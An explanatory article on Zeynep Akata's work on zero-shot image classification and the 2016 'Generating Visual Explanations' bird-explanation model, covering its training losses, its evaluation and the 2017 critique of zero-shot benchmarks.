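# Generating Visual Explanations and Zeynep Akata's research on zero-shot learning and explainable AI

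## Zero-shot learning and bird descriptions at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, 2014 to 2016

*Generating Visual Explanations*, by Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), describes a neural network that identifies the species of a bird in a photograph and generates an explanation in plain English. For example, its explanation for a western grebe is that the bird has a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye. People who rely on an image classifier would like such explanations, but a sentence can fit the picture and still give them no information about how the network reached its decision.

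The six authors worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics (MPI-INF) in Saarbrücken. Zeynep Akata, the second author, worked on zero-shot learning before she turned to explanation. In zero-shot learning, a model classifies images of classes for which it had no labelled training images, using other information about those classes. Sentences that Akata and her co-workers gathered for zero-shot learning became the training data for the explanation model.

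Akata received her doctorate in 2014 under Cordelia Schmid at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, in Grenoble. According to Helmholtz Munich's *Zeynep Akata*, she was also a research scientist at the Xerox Research Centre Europe during her doctoral studies. Her CV, the Institute for Explainable Machine Learning's *Zeynep Akata*, lists postdoctoral posts with Bernt Schiele at MPI-INF (2014–17) and Trevor Darrell at Berkeley (2016–17), then an assistant professorship in Amsterdam (2017–19) and a chair in Tübingen (2019–23). She was also a senior group leader at MPI-INF from 2017 to 2023. Since 2024 she has directed Helmholtz Munich's Institute for Explainable Machine Learning and held a professorship at the Technical University of Munich.

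### Networks, birds and attributes

A convolutional network is a neural network for images. It slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the picture and records where each one responds strongly. Further layers do the same to the results, so early filters detect edges and colours and later ones detect larger patterns, such as a beak. A network trained on a large photo collection is useful for other tasks too. Researchers remove its last step, which outputs class names, and use the list of numbers just before it as image features. GoogLeNet, a 2014 network used in much of this work, produces 1,024 of these numbers per picture.

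An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a neural network for sequences such as sentences. It takes in one word at a time and after each word updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory of the sentence so far. When it reads a sentence, the average of the lists from every word can represent the whole sentence. To write a sentence, it uses its memory to compute a probability for every word in the vocabulary, picks a word, and takes that word as its next input.

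Researchers used birds to study fine-grained classification, the task of telling apart very similar classes, because some species are hard to distinguish. Some pairs of sparrow species defeat even expert birdwatchers. For *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, known as CUB, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 species from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with about 60 for most species. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, filtered the photographs. The first baseline that Wah and colleagues ran on uncropped photographs classified 10.3% of them correctly.

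The same workers also annotated each picture with attributes, nameable visual properties that many species share. CUB has 312 attributes in 28 groups, and the group for belly colour has 15 choices. Averaging the annotations over all the pictures of a species gives a vector with 312 entries. If workers ticked "red eye" in 45 of a species' 60 photographs, the entry for that attribute is 0.75. A vector that represents a class in this way is called a class embedding.

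A program can use class embeddings much as people use a field guide, a comparison from *Multi-Cue Zero-Shot Learning with Strong Supervision* (Akata, Malinowski and colleagues, 2016). Someone who has read that the black-footed albatross is a large sea bird with black feet and a curved beak may recognise the first one they see. In the usual test on CUB, the model trains on labelled photographs of 150 species (the seen classes), then sorts photographs of the other 50 (the unseen classes) using only their class embeddings. Guessing would score 2%. The test is easier than it looks, because the model chooses only among the 50 unseen species and because, as Caltech warns on the dataset's page, CUB pictures overlap with ImageNet, which researchers commonly use to train their feature networks. Akata returned to the faults of zero-shot testing in 2017.

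### The compatibility function

The most popular method before 2013, Direct Attribute Prediction, trained one classifier for each attribute and then combined their outputs into a score for each class. It treated attributes as independent of one another, which they are not, and it optimised the wrong thing: the attribute classifiers learned to predict attributes, and nothing in their training rewarded getting the species right. Akata, Perronnin and colleagues (2013), in *Label-Embedding for Attribute-Based Classification*, replaced the two steps with a single function that measures how well an image and a class go together:

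$$F(x, y) = \theta(x)^{\top} W \varphi(y)$$

Here $x$ is an image with features $\theta(x)$, and $y$ is a class with embedding $\varphi(y)$. The matrix $W$ contains learned weights, with a row for every image feature and a column for every attribute. With GoogLeNet features and CUB attributes, it has 1,024 × 312 weights, or about 320,000. To classify an image, the program computes $F$ for every candidate class and chooses the class with the highest score.

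A toy case shows the mechanism. Suppose that there are only two attributes, "red eye" and "barred wing", with +1 for present and −1 for absent, and only two image features, one that goes up with red near the head and one that goes up with stripes on the wing. (Real features seldom have so plain a meaning.) Training on species A, B and C has produced a $W$ with the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). A new photograph has the features (2, 3). Multiplying them by $W$ gives 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.4 for "red eye" and 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.6 for "barred wing". The score of each species follows from its attributes:

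| Species | Labelled photographs in training | Red eye | Barred wing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | +1 | −1 | 2.4 − 2.6 = −0.2 |
| B | yes | −1 | +1 | −2.4 + 2.6 = 0.2 |
| C | yes | −1 | −1 | −2.4 − 2.6 = −5.0 |
| D | no | +1 | +1 | 2.4 + 2.6 = 5.0 |

The model gives species D the highest score, although its training included no pictures of that species. It had learned to recognize red eyes from species A and barred wings from species B, and D's attribute vector lists both traits.

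Training starts from a random $W$. The program draws a labelled photograph and looks for a wrong species whose score is higher than the right one's or within a margin of 1 of it. If it finds one, it adds a small multiple of $\theta(x)[\varphi(y_{\text{right}}) - \varphi(y_{\text{wrong}})]^{\top}$ to $W$, which raises the right score relative to the wrong one. After many thousands of these corrections, $W$ relates image features to attributes. It contains no entry for any particular species, so one can swap in the vectors of 50 new species at test time without changing $W$.

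*Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (Akata, Perronnin and colleagues, 2015), the longer journal version of the work, reports 26.9% accuracy on the 50 unseen CUB species, against 12.3% for Direct Attribute Prediction with the same image features. The label-embedding model's score for a species is a sum of one term per attribute, so the terms can be read as its reasons for choosing species D, such as the red eye (2.4) and the barred wing (2.6). These reasons are faithful in the sense that they reflect the computation behind the decision. In a less noticed result, Akata and her co-authors also checked how well the two methods predicted the attributes themselves, using a measure on which 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. On CUB, the label-embedding model scored 59.4% and Direct Attribute Prediction 64.8%, even though the label-embedding model was about twice as accurate at naming the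 species. A large term for "red eye" was therefore rather weak evidence that the photograph showed a red eye.

### Replacing attributes with text

Attributes take a lot of work to annotate, especially when classes are alike, because separating similar classes requires more attributes. At MPI-INF, Akata studied how far free text could replace them. She and colleagues at the University of Michigan kept the compatibility function and changed only its inputs. *Evaluation of Output Embeddings for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Akata, Reed and colleagues, 2014), which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2015, compared attributes with several class embeddings that need no human annotation. One was Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words that tend to surround it, here in the whole of the English Wikipedia. Another was a count of the words in the Wikipedia article on each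 species.

On CUB, attributes reached 50.1% accuracy, Word2Vec vectors 28.4% and word counts 22.1%. The gap of almost 22 points between attributes and Word2Vec had a lot to do with the dataset containing only birds. On a dataset of 50 quite different animals, the best text vectors came within 8 points of attributes. An encyclopaedia article is enough to separate a seal from a leopard, but much of it is about things one cannot see in a photograph. When the researchers trained Word2Vec on specialised writing about birds instead of Wikipedia, accuracy fell to 22.5%, though the bird collection was also about 800 times smaller.

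Better image features improved zero-shot learning more than better class embeddings did in the two years after 2013. With the same attributes, accuracy rose from 19.0% with older, hand-designed image features to 40.3% with features from AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and to 50.1% with features from GoogLeNet.

Two 2016 papers addressed the attribute problem in different ways. In the multi-cue paper, Akata and colleagues kept using text from the web and compensated for its weakness by training on 19 boxes cut from each photograph: the whole picture and 18 smaller regions, such as the head and the body. For the other paper, the researchers collected better text.

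### Ten sentences for every bird

In *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions*, Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016) suspected that text had performed worse than attributes because the language models were too simple, and that stronger models would need many sentences describing individual images. No such collection existed for birds, so they had Mechanical Turk workers write ten one-sentence descriptions of each CUB image, nearly 118,000 in all. The workers did the same for 8,189 flower photographs.

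The instructions required sentences of at least ten words that described only the bird's appearance, not the background or what the bird was doing, and used no figures of speech. The researchers did not tell the workers the species, and told those who recognised it not to name it. A labelled diagram of a bird's parts gave non-experts the vocabulary. A typical description mentions "brown and white stripes all over its body" and a brown tail that sticks up.

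Reed and colleagues then dropped the matrix $W$ from the compatibility function. The score became $\theta(v)^{\top}\varphi(t)$, where $v$ is an image, $t$ is a sentence and $\varphi$ is a neural network that turns the sentence into 1,024 numbers, as many as GoogLeNet produces for the image. The method allows both networks to be trained together, but in the experiments they trained only the text network. The symmetric training objective penalised the model when an image matched sentences about another species better than its own sentence, and when a sentence matched images of another species better than its own image.

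The best text network processed the words through a few convolutional layers and then a recurrent network. It correctly classified 56.8% of the images of unseen species, compared with 53.0% for a plain LSTM (a type of recurrent network) over words and 50.4% for attributes under the same objective. Attributes did slightly better in the reverse task of finding pictures that fit a class description, where 50.0% of the top 50 pictures were of the right species, against 48.7% for sentences. Attributes were still competitive when the model learned from two sentences per training image, but the neural text encoders were clearly ahead from about four.

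Much of the improvement seems to have come from the sentences themselves. Even an encoder that recorded only which words occurred in a description, not their order, scored 44.1% with the new sentences, twice the score for word counts from Wikipedia in the earlier paper. The two set-ups differ in several details, but attributes scored almost the same in both, so better image features are unlikely to explain the increase.

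For the 56.8% result, Reed and colleagues represented each unseen species by averaging the encodings of all the sentences that workers had written about its test images, several hundred per species. The model was trained without labelled pictures of these species, as zero-shot learning requires, but people had described dozens of pictures of each one. The comparison with attributes is still fair, because CUB's attribute vectors are also averages over annotated pictures. But the averaged sentences contain far more description than a single field guide entry. With a single sentence as the query, the share of correct pictures among the top 50 fell from 48.7% to 20.7%.

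For anyone who wanted a machine to explain itself in English, the collection was a windfall. Hendricks and colleagues point out that every CUB image now came with both a species label and sentences, a combination they found in no other dataset of images and sentences. They had considered attributes and saw several drawbacks: annotation takes experts, each new class means revising the list, and a list of properties is not the sort of explanation that people expect. (They give the number of sentences as five per image, where Reed and colleagues have ten.)

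They also stress that nobody had collected these sentences as explanations. A worker who did not know the species could not say why the bird belonged to it or which features set it apart from related species. "A white bird with grey wings" follows the rules but fits several species. Nor had any worker seen a classifier's output. A network trained to write from these sentences learns how people describe birds of a given kind, but the data include no sentences about how a decision was made.

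## Generating Visual Explanations, 2016: how the model works and what the tests showed

Lisa Anne Hendricks, Marcus Rohrbach, Jeff Donahue and Trevor Darrell at Berkeley wrote the paper with Akata and Schiele at MPI-INF. They released a preprint in March 2016 and published the final version at the European Conference on Computer Vision later that year. The kind of explanation they wanted did not require training sentences about classifiers.

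Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspective explanations from justifications. An introspective explanation describes how the model reached its output, as in "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation". A justification gives visible evidence that fits the output, such as the bird's red eyes. They chose justification because it may be more useful to people who know little about computer vision. A justification can be true of the bird and a sensible reason for the label even if the classifier did not use that evidence.

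They also sort sentences by the information used to write them. A description uses only the image. "A large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" is true of the western grebe in their example photograph, but it could also describe a Laysan albatross. A definition uses only the class, so it lists what western grebes generally look like and may include features that a particular photograph does not show. An explanation uses both, so it should mention features that are visible in the picture and set the species apart, such as the grebe's red eye.

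### From photograph to sentence

The image features come from a bird classifier that Darrell helped develop, described in *Compact Bilinear Pooling* (2015). Its convolutional network produces 512 filter responses at each position in the picture. Multiplying every response by every other would give about 262,000 products, which record the patterns that occur together at that position. The method approximates these products with 8,192 numbers. The classifier trained on 5,994 CUB photographs, with species labels but no boxes around the birds, and correctly identified the species in 84.0% of the 5,794 test photographs. This is ordinary classification, not zero-shot learning, because the training photographs cover all 200 species.

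The last layer of the classifier predicts a species from the 8,192 numbers. The sentence generator receives the same numbers and the predicted species.

The generator has two stacked LSTMs. The first takes the previous word and passes its output to the second, which also receives the image features and a vector for the predicted species. The program draws each word at random according to the second LSTM's probabilities and stops when it draws an end marker.

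The researchers tried several ways to represent the species. The one that worked best resembles the class embeddings used in zero-shot learning. They trained a separate LSTM to write sentences about images, then averaged its memory over the sentences for each species. This input helps when the image features are ambiguous, for example when a red patch could be an eye or an eyebrow. But it also allows the generator to mention a red eye because the species usually has one, even if the photograph doesn't show it.

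### Learning from human sentences

The training objective has two parts. The first, the relevance loss, teaches the generator to reproduce what people wrote about each image:

$$L_R = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(w_k \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}, I, C)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $C$ is its species, and $w_1$ to $w_K$ are the words of one human sentence. The program averages this sum over the examples it processes together. If the generator gives the next human word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss, while a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Minimising the loss therefore makes the human sentences more probable.

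The relevance loss is missing its minus sign in both versions of the paper. Minimising the formula as printed would make the human sentences as improbable as possible. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the trained model generates sentences much like the human ones.

### Rewarding sentences that identify the species

Many of the human sentences fit several species, so a generator that only imitates them will often do the same. The discriminative loss is meant to correct this. Hendricks and colleagues first trained a second classifier, a single-layer LSTM that predicts the species from a sentence alone, and then froze its weights. During training the generator samples a whole sentence $s$, and the sentence classifier computes the reward:

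$$R_D(s) = p(C \mid s)$$

The reward is the probability of the correct species given only the sentence. It applies to complete sentences because a single word is seldom enough to identify a species. Many birds are black and many have red eyes, but "an all black bird with a bright red eye" points to a bronzed cowbird.

The sentence classifier receives no image. A sentence about a red eye earns the same reward whether or not the eye is visible in the photograph, and only the relevance loss ties the wording to the picture. The combined objective, which training minimises, is

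$$L = L_R - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s \mid I, C)}\left[R_D(s)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the sentences that the generator might produce, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward relative to imitation.

Neural networks normally learn by following a gradient, which measures how the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. Sampling words gets in the way of this. A small change in a weight may make the word "red" a little more probable, but the sampled sentence either contains the word or does not, and its reward stays the same. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave a way round the problem, called REINFORCE. It uses the gradient of the sentence's probability, which does change smoothly. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

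$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R_D(s)] = \sum_s R_D(s)\,\nabla p(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_D(s)\,\nabla \log p(s)\right]$$

The last expression is an average over sampled sentences, so the program can estimate it by sampling. It draws a sentence, computes the weight change that would make that sentence more probable, and applies the change in proportion to the reward.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the photograph shows a bronzed cowbird and the generator can write only two sentences. A single weight $w$ controls its preference: the larger $w$ is, the more probable the sentence about the red eye, whose probability is $1/(1+e^{-w})$. With $\lambda$ and the step size both set to 1, the reward changes $w$ as follows:

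| Sampled sentence | Probability | Reward | Gradient of log-probability | Change in $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a black bird with a pointy beak" | 0.8 | 0.05 | −0.2 | −0.01 |
| "a black bird with a red eye" | 0.2 | 0.60 | +0.8 | +0.48 |

Sampling a sentence makes it more probable, even if it is uninformative. But the reward for the sentence about the red eye, 0.60, is twelve times the reward for the sentence about the beak, 0.05. Although the program samples the beak sentence four times as often, the average change is 0.8 × (−0.01) + 0.2 × 0.48 = +0.088 in favor of the red eye sentence, so the generator gradually becomes more likely to produce it.

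Williams also allowed for a baseline, a number that the program subtracts from every reward. If the baseline is the average reward, here 0.16, the two changes become +0.022 and +0.352. Both are now in the right direction, and their average is still +0.088. The formula in the 2016 paper has no baseline.

### Five models compared

Hendricks and colleagues compared the full model with four reduced versions. The description model receives only the image. The definition model receives only the species, so it writes the same sentence for every bird of that species. The explanation-label model receives both but trains without the discriminative loss. The explanation-discriminative model trains with that loss but does not receive the species.

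To measure image relevance, they compared each generated sentence with the human sentences for the same photograph, using two scores, METEOR and CIDEr. METEOR matches words and their synonyms. In *CIDEr*, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed the other score to measure how closely a sentence agrees with the way most people describe an image. It compares phrases of one to four words and gives rare phrases more weight. A phrase used for every image in the dataset has a rarity weight of log 1 = 0, while one used for a hundredth of the images has a weight of log 100 = 4.6. "Red eye" therefore counts for much more than "this bird". Vedantam and colleagues warn that the most typical human description is often not the one people like best.

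To measure class relevance, Hendricks and colleagues pooled all the human-written sentences about each species. Class similarity is the CIDEr score of a generated sentence against the pool for the correct species. Class rank is where the correct species placed when they scored the sentence against all 200 pools, with 1 as the best result. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the five models' sentences from best to worst.

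| Model | Input | Discriminative loss | METEOR | CIDEr | Class similarity | Class rank | Mean expert rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | image | no | 27.7 | 42.0 | 35.30 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Definition | species | no | 27.9 | 43.8 | 42.60 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Explanation-label | both | no | 28.1 | 44.7 | 40.86 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Explanation-discriminative | image | yes | 28.8 | 51.9 | 43.61 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
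| Explanation (full model) | both | yes | 29.2 | 56.7 | 52.25 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

The full model did best on every measure. Most of its lead in CIDEr came from the discriminative loss, which added 12.0 points when the model also received the species and 9.9 when it did not. This is a success for the method because the reward did not directly train the generator to match human wording. Presumably the reward led the generator to mention distinctive details more often, which CIDEr weights more heavily.

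The definition model receives no image, yet it scored higher than the description model on both measures of image relevance. Birds of one species look much alike, so a stock sentence about the species overlaps with what people wrote about a particular photograph. The definition model also received the correct species label every time, because the scores cover only photographs that the classifier had identified correctly.

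For the conference version, Hendricks and colleagues retrained the definition model with the discriminative loss. Its CIDEr score rose to 51.7, almost level with the 51.9 of the model that received the image but not the species. Adding the photograph to a model that already has the species improves CIDEr by only 0.9 points without the discriminative loss and 5.0 points with it, so a high score is weak evidence that a sentence reports what is in the picture.

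Some of the examples do show the full model using the image. The definition model gives every downy woodpecker a red spot on its head, whereas the full model mentions the spot for a bird that has one and omits it for a bird that does not. A later human evaluation suggests that the model was far from reliable at matching its sentences to the image. For *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) asked Mechanical Turk workers about sentences from the 2016 model for 2,000 test photographs. They judged 76.64% of the phrases correct, but found every phrase correct in only about half of the sentences. The same paper introduced a "phrase-critic" to check sentences against the image.

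### The human evidence

The two bird watchers judged 91 images. Random ranking of five sentences would give each model an average rank of 3, so the full model's 2.78 is a modest improvement. Its lead over the definition model is 0.14. If both watchers had ranked all 91 sets at random, the gap between any two models would have had a standard deviation of about 0.17, so a lead of this size could easily be chance. The lead over the description model, 0.33, is more convincing. (The preprint names the description model as the runner-up, but its own table puts the definition model second, and the conference version corrects the text.)

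The conference version adds a larger test with non-experts. Five Mechanical Turk workers read a generated sentence and chose which of two photographs it referred to. Hendricks and colleagues counted an image as correct if at least four of the five chose it. Across 200 images, one per species, the explanations succeeded for 56% and the descriptions for 52%, a difference of eight images. Both human tests measured whether a sentence suits a bird, not whether it gives the classifier's reason.

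### When the species is wrong

The preprint includes an experiment that the conference version leaves out. The researchers gave the generator photographs of a Baltimore oriole, a cliff swallow and a painted bunting, pairing each with both correct and incorrect species labels. When they labelled the cliff swallow "painted bunting", the generated sentence mentioned a red belly and a blue head, colours that the bird in the photograph did not have. For the oriole with the same label, the generator produced "a colorful bird with a red belly green head and a yellow throat", exactly the sentence it produced for the real bunting.

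Hendricks and colleagues conclude that some labels strongly influence the text. They say the image also seems to play a part, because red and yellow are close to the oriole's true yellow-orange. The identical sentence for the bunting weakens that argument, but the different result for the swallow shows that the image had some effect.

In place of this experiment, the conference version shows photographs that the classifier got wrong. It mistook a Laysan albatross for a cactus wren, and the generator justified the error with "a brown and white spotted bird with a long pointed beak". Generating Visual Explanations notes that in such cases the text often mentions features common to the image and the predicted species. The sentence is therefore a reasonable account of how someone might confuse the two birds, but users can't tell from a plausible sentence that the classifier made a mistake.

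The sentence classifier identified the species from 59.13% of the full model's sentences, but from only 22% of human sentences that it had not trained on. The generator may mention distinctive features more consistently than people do, but it may also have learned phrases that suit this classifier, since its training rewarded it for doing so. Hendricks and colleagues therefore call the classifier's accuracy an "unfair metric" and rely on the CIDEr-based measures instead. Even those measures can miss that the sentences sometimes fail to distinguish closely related species. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a blue-winged warbler that the 2016 model described as yellow with a black wing and a black pointed beak, a description that also fits a common yellowthroat.

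### What connects the sentence to the decision

The training does not tie the sentence to how the bird classifier chose the species. The generator receives the classifier's features and its answer, but not the weights of the last layer, which determine how much each feature counted. If someone replaced that layer with one that weighed the features differently but chose the same species for a given photograph, the generator would receive the same inputs and produce the same sentences with the same probabilities, even though the reasons for the decision had changed. The label-embedding models of zero-shot learning were less fluent, but their scores could be broken down into the terms that produced the decision.

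The explanations are especially unlikely to mention the background, because Reed and colleagues had told the workers who wrote the training sentences not to describe it. The bird classifier processes the whole photograph, so it could recognise grebes partly by the water around them. A generator trained on those sentences would tend to cite the bird's neck, beak and eye, even if the classification had depended on the water.

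Park, Hendricks and colleagues, a group that included five of the six original authors, acknowledged this limit in *Attentive Explanations* (2016), where they classed the 2016 system as a justification model. They argued that justifications help people who would find an account of the network's internal workings hard to follow. This argument is persuasive for users who want to learn about birds, because they can look for the red eye and check, but less so for users who must decide whether to trust the classifier. *Generating Visual Explanations* notes that people are more likely to trust systems that justify their predictions, and this model can justify wrong predictions too. The paper also predicts that later models will look "deeper" into networks and perhaps begin to explain their internal mechanisms.

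## Zero-Shot Learning: The Good, the Bad and the Ugly, 2017, and what followed

By 2017 new zero-shot methods were appearing quickly, and it was hard to tell which were better. Yongqin Xian, a doctoral student at MPI-INF, tested ten of them under the same conditions with Schiele and Akata. Their paper, *Zero-Shot Learning: The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, appeared at the CVPR conference that year. They found that many published results were not comparable, and that in some tests the models had already benefited from labelled pictures of the "unseen" classes.

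### Unseen classes in the training data

The methods took their image features from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, usually on a subset of 1,000 classes with about 1,000 pictures each. Researchers tended not to count this step as training. But the 1,000 classes included some of the classes that the zero-shot tests treated as unseen:

| Dataset | Contents | Unseen classes | Also in the ImageNet subset | Examples |
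|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA (Animals with Attributes) | 50 animals | 10 | 6 | chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard |
| aPY (Attribute Pascal and Yahoo) | 32 mixed classes | 12 | 7 | zebra, mug, carriage |
| SUN | 717 kinds of scene | 72 | 6 | restaurant, bridge, tent |
| CUB | 200 birds | 50 | 1 | indigo bunting |

A network trained on a thousand labelled chimpanzee pictures produces features that separate chimpanzees well from other animals. The zero-shot model then only has to match pictures that are already grouped to the right attributes. All the methods scored higher on the overlapping classes than on the rest.

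Other faults were more ordinary. The published SUN results for two methods, SSE and ESZSL, used 10 unseen classes instead of the usual 72. With all 72, SSE's accuracy dropped from 74.5% to 54.5%. SYNC's published result used features from a network pre-trained on MIT Places, a collection of scenes that shares classes with SUN, which raised its accuracy by almost four points. SSE also had a published accuracy of 76.3% on AWA, but Xian, Schiele and Akata reached only 64.9% with the original code and features. Even when they tuned its settings on the test set, which unfairly inflates accuracy, they reached only 73.8%.

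### The new protocol

For each dataset, they chose the same number of unseen classes as before, but took none from the ImageNet subset. They also set aside validation classes for choosing a method's settings. On CUB, for example, developers train a model on 100 species, tune it on another 50, and use the remaining 50 only for the final test.

The new protocol averages accuracy over classes rather than over pictures. AWA2, a later version of the animal dataset, has 1,645 pictures of horses and 100 of moles. In a test on these two animals, a model that labeled every picture "horse" would get 94% of the pictures right, but its per-class accuracy would be 50%.

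The biggest change was the move to generalized zero-shot learning, in which a test picture may belong to any class, seen or unseen, and the model chooses among all of them. The usual test rules out the seen classes in advance, which nobody can do in practice. The generalized test also needs pictures of the seen classes, so the new splits hold some back from training.

This gives two accuracies, $s$ on pictures of seen classes and $u$ on pictures of unseen classes. Xian, Schiele and Akata combined them with the harmonic mean:

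$$H = \frac{2su}{s+u}$$

The harmonic mean $H$ is high only if accuracy is high on both seen and unseen classes. ALE, the label-embedding method that Akata had worked on since 2013, scored 23.7% on unseen birds and 62.8% on seen ones in CUB, so $H$ = 2 × 23.7 × 62.8 / 86.5 = 34.4. Direct Attribute Prediction (DAP) scored 0.0% on the unseen animals in AWA and 88.7% on the seen ones. The ordinary average of these scores is about 44, but their harmonic mean is 0, which better reflects DAP's failure to recognise unseen classes.

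### Results for ten methods

The next table gives the percentage accuracy of the ten methods, all using features from ResNet-101, a 2015 network. ALE, SJE, DeViSE, ESZSL and LATEM learn compatibility functions between images and classes. SJE is the model from Akata's 2014 comparison of class embeddings. DAP predicts attributes one by one, CMT maps images to word vectors, and ConSE, SSE and SYNC represent new classes as mixtures of familiar ones.

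| Method | AWA, old split | AWA, new split | CUB, old split | CUB, new split | CUB generalized, unseen | CUB generalized, seen | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 57.1 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 1.7 | 67.9 | 3.3 |
| ConSE | 63.6 | 45.6 | 36.7 | 34.3 | 1.6 | 72.2 | 3.1 |
| CMT | 58.9 | 39.5 | 37.3 | 34.6 | 7.2 | 49.8 | 12.6 |
| SSE | 68.8 | 60.1 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 8.5 | 46.9 | 14.4 |
| LATEM | 74.8 | 55.1 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 15.2 | 57.3 | 24.0 |
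| ALE | 78.6 | 59.9 | 53.2 | 54.9 | 23.7 | 62.8 | 34.4 |
| DeViSE | 72.9 | 54.2 | 53.2 | 52.0 | 23.8 | 53.0 | 32.8 |
| SJE | 76.7 | 65.6 | 55.3 | 53.9 | 23.5 | 59.2 | 33.6 |
| ESZSL | 74.7 | 58.2 | 55.1 | 53.9 | 12.6 | 63.8 | 21.0 |
| SYNC | 72.2 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 55.6 | 11.5 | 70.9 | 19.8 |

On AWA, every method lost between 9 and 20 points under the new split. On CUB, where only one species had overlapped, no method's score changed by more than 3 points. Leaked classes would explain this pattern, but the size of the drop may also reflect harder test classes, since the new split tests different animals. On aPY, where the overlap was about as large as on AWA, ALE improved from 30.9% to 39.7%.

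The order of the methods changed too. On AWA, ALE lost first place to SJE, and SSE rose from seventh to second. Averaged over the four attribute datasets, SYNC ranked highest on the old splits and ALE on the new ones, followed by DeViSE and SJE. Two of the top three were Akata's own methods, but she and her co-authors released the splits and features so that outsiders could check the result.

Generalized zero-shot learning was much harder. ALE picked the right species for 54.9% of the unseen birds when it chose among the 50 unseen species, but for only 23.7% when it chose among all 200. So for more than half of the birds it had identified correctly among the 50, some seen species scored higher than the right one. This bias comes from training, which raises the scores of seen classes on pictures that resemble theirs and never rewards a high score for an unseen class. As a result, the model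 tends to label an unseen sparrow as a seen sparrow that looks like it.

The fifth dataset was ImageNet. The models trained on 1,000 classes and then classified pictures from about 20,000 others, with Word2Vec vectors as class embeddings because nobody had annotated attributes for so many classes. The best method, SYNC, got 0.96% right, which is about 190 times better than guessing but too low to be of practical use. It reached 15.8% on the 500 classes with the most pictures and 5.8% on the 500 with the fewest, so the number of classes was not the only difficulty. Flaws in the test may also have lowered the scores. *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* (2019) proposed a replacement that leaves out ambiguous pictures and overlapping classes.

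### AWA2 and a leak in the new splits

Christoph Lampert, who had helped create AWA and DAP, joined the group for a longer journal version, *Zero-Shot Learning* by Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2018). The AWA photographs were not publicly available, so researchers could use only features already extracted from them. The group therefore collected 37,322 new pictures of the same 50 kinds of animal, all with licences that allow redistribution, and called the dataset AWA2.

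To check that AWA2 could replace the original, they trained each method on one dataset and tested it on the other. SYNC scored about 54% on both test sets after training on the old pictures, and about 47% on both after training on the new ones. So the test pictures were interchangeable, but training on different pictures of the same animals could lower a method's score by seven points. SJE's score dropped almost four points between the two datasets because tuning had produced different values. Small gaps in zero-shot tables, including the one above, therefore don't mean much.

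The journal version also added GFZSL, a method that models each class as a distribution of feature vectors. It ranked first in the ordinary test on the attribute datasets, with 49.3% on CUB, but in the generalized test it recognised no birds from unseen classes.

Other researchers adopted the new splits quickly. *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017), which appeared within months, reported results on both the old and new splits. It reported 85.81% on AWA and 88.5% on SUN under the old splits, but called these figures "inconclusive in the strictest definition of zero-shot learning". On the AWA2 download page, ISTA (2017), the Austrian research institute where Lampert works, tells users of pre-trained features to use only the new split.

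The new splits also had a fault, which Xian and colleagues corrected in Version 2.0, released in 2020. They reported that the correction made no significant difference to performance. The fault was probably that some pictures of seen classes were in both the training set and the test set. *Learning To Identify Seen, Unseen And Unknown In Open World* (2025) describes such a leak in an earlier version of the benchmark. The leak affected the results first published in *A Boundary Based Out-of-Distribution Classifier for Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (2020), which Chen, Lan and colleagues later recomputed on corrected data. Such a leak inflates accuracy on seen classes but does not affect accuracy on unseen classes, so it matters only in the generalized test.

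### Correcting the bias towards seen classes

The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty from the score of every seen class. Suppose a photograph of an unseen sparrow species scores 3.1 for its own species and 3.4 for a seen one. A penalty of 0.5 lowers the seen species to 2.9, so the model picks the correct species. The drawback is that some pictures of seen species now get an unseen name. *From Classical to Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) combined such a penalty with tuning suited to the generalized test. The average performance of eight existing methods rose from 28.5 to 42.2 on CUB and from 28.2 to 57.1 on AWA2. Much of the earlier poor performance therefore came from scoring seen and unseen classes on different scales, and the models had learned more about the unseen classes than their first results suggested.

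Xian, Schiele and Akata, with Tobias Lorenz, addressed the cause instead in 2018. The classifier has no examples of unseen classes, so they generated artificial ones. Their method uses two competing networks. A generator takes a class embedding and random numbers and outputs artificial image features, while a second network learns to distinguish these from real ones. An extra loss favours features from which a classifier can recognise the class, much as the discriminative loss of the 2016 explanation model favours sentences that identify the class. After training on seen classes, the generator takes the embeddings of the unseen classes and produces as many artificial examples as needed. An ordinary classifier can then be trained on all the classes together.

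In 2019 Akata worked with Edgar Schönfeld, Darrell and others on a related method that used two autoencoders, networks that compress an input to a short code and reconstruct the input from it. They trained one on image features and the other on class embeddings, with both trained to produce matching codes for the same class. The final classifier trains on these codes. Because the codes match, one made from an unseen animal's attributes can stand in for one made from its picture.

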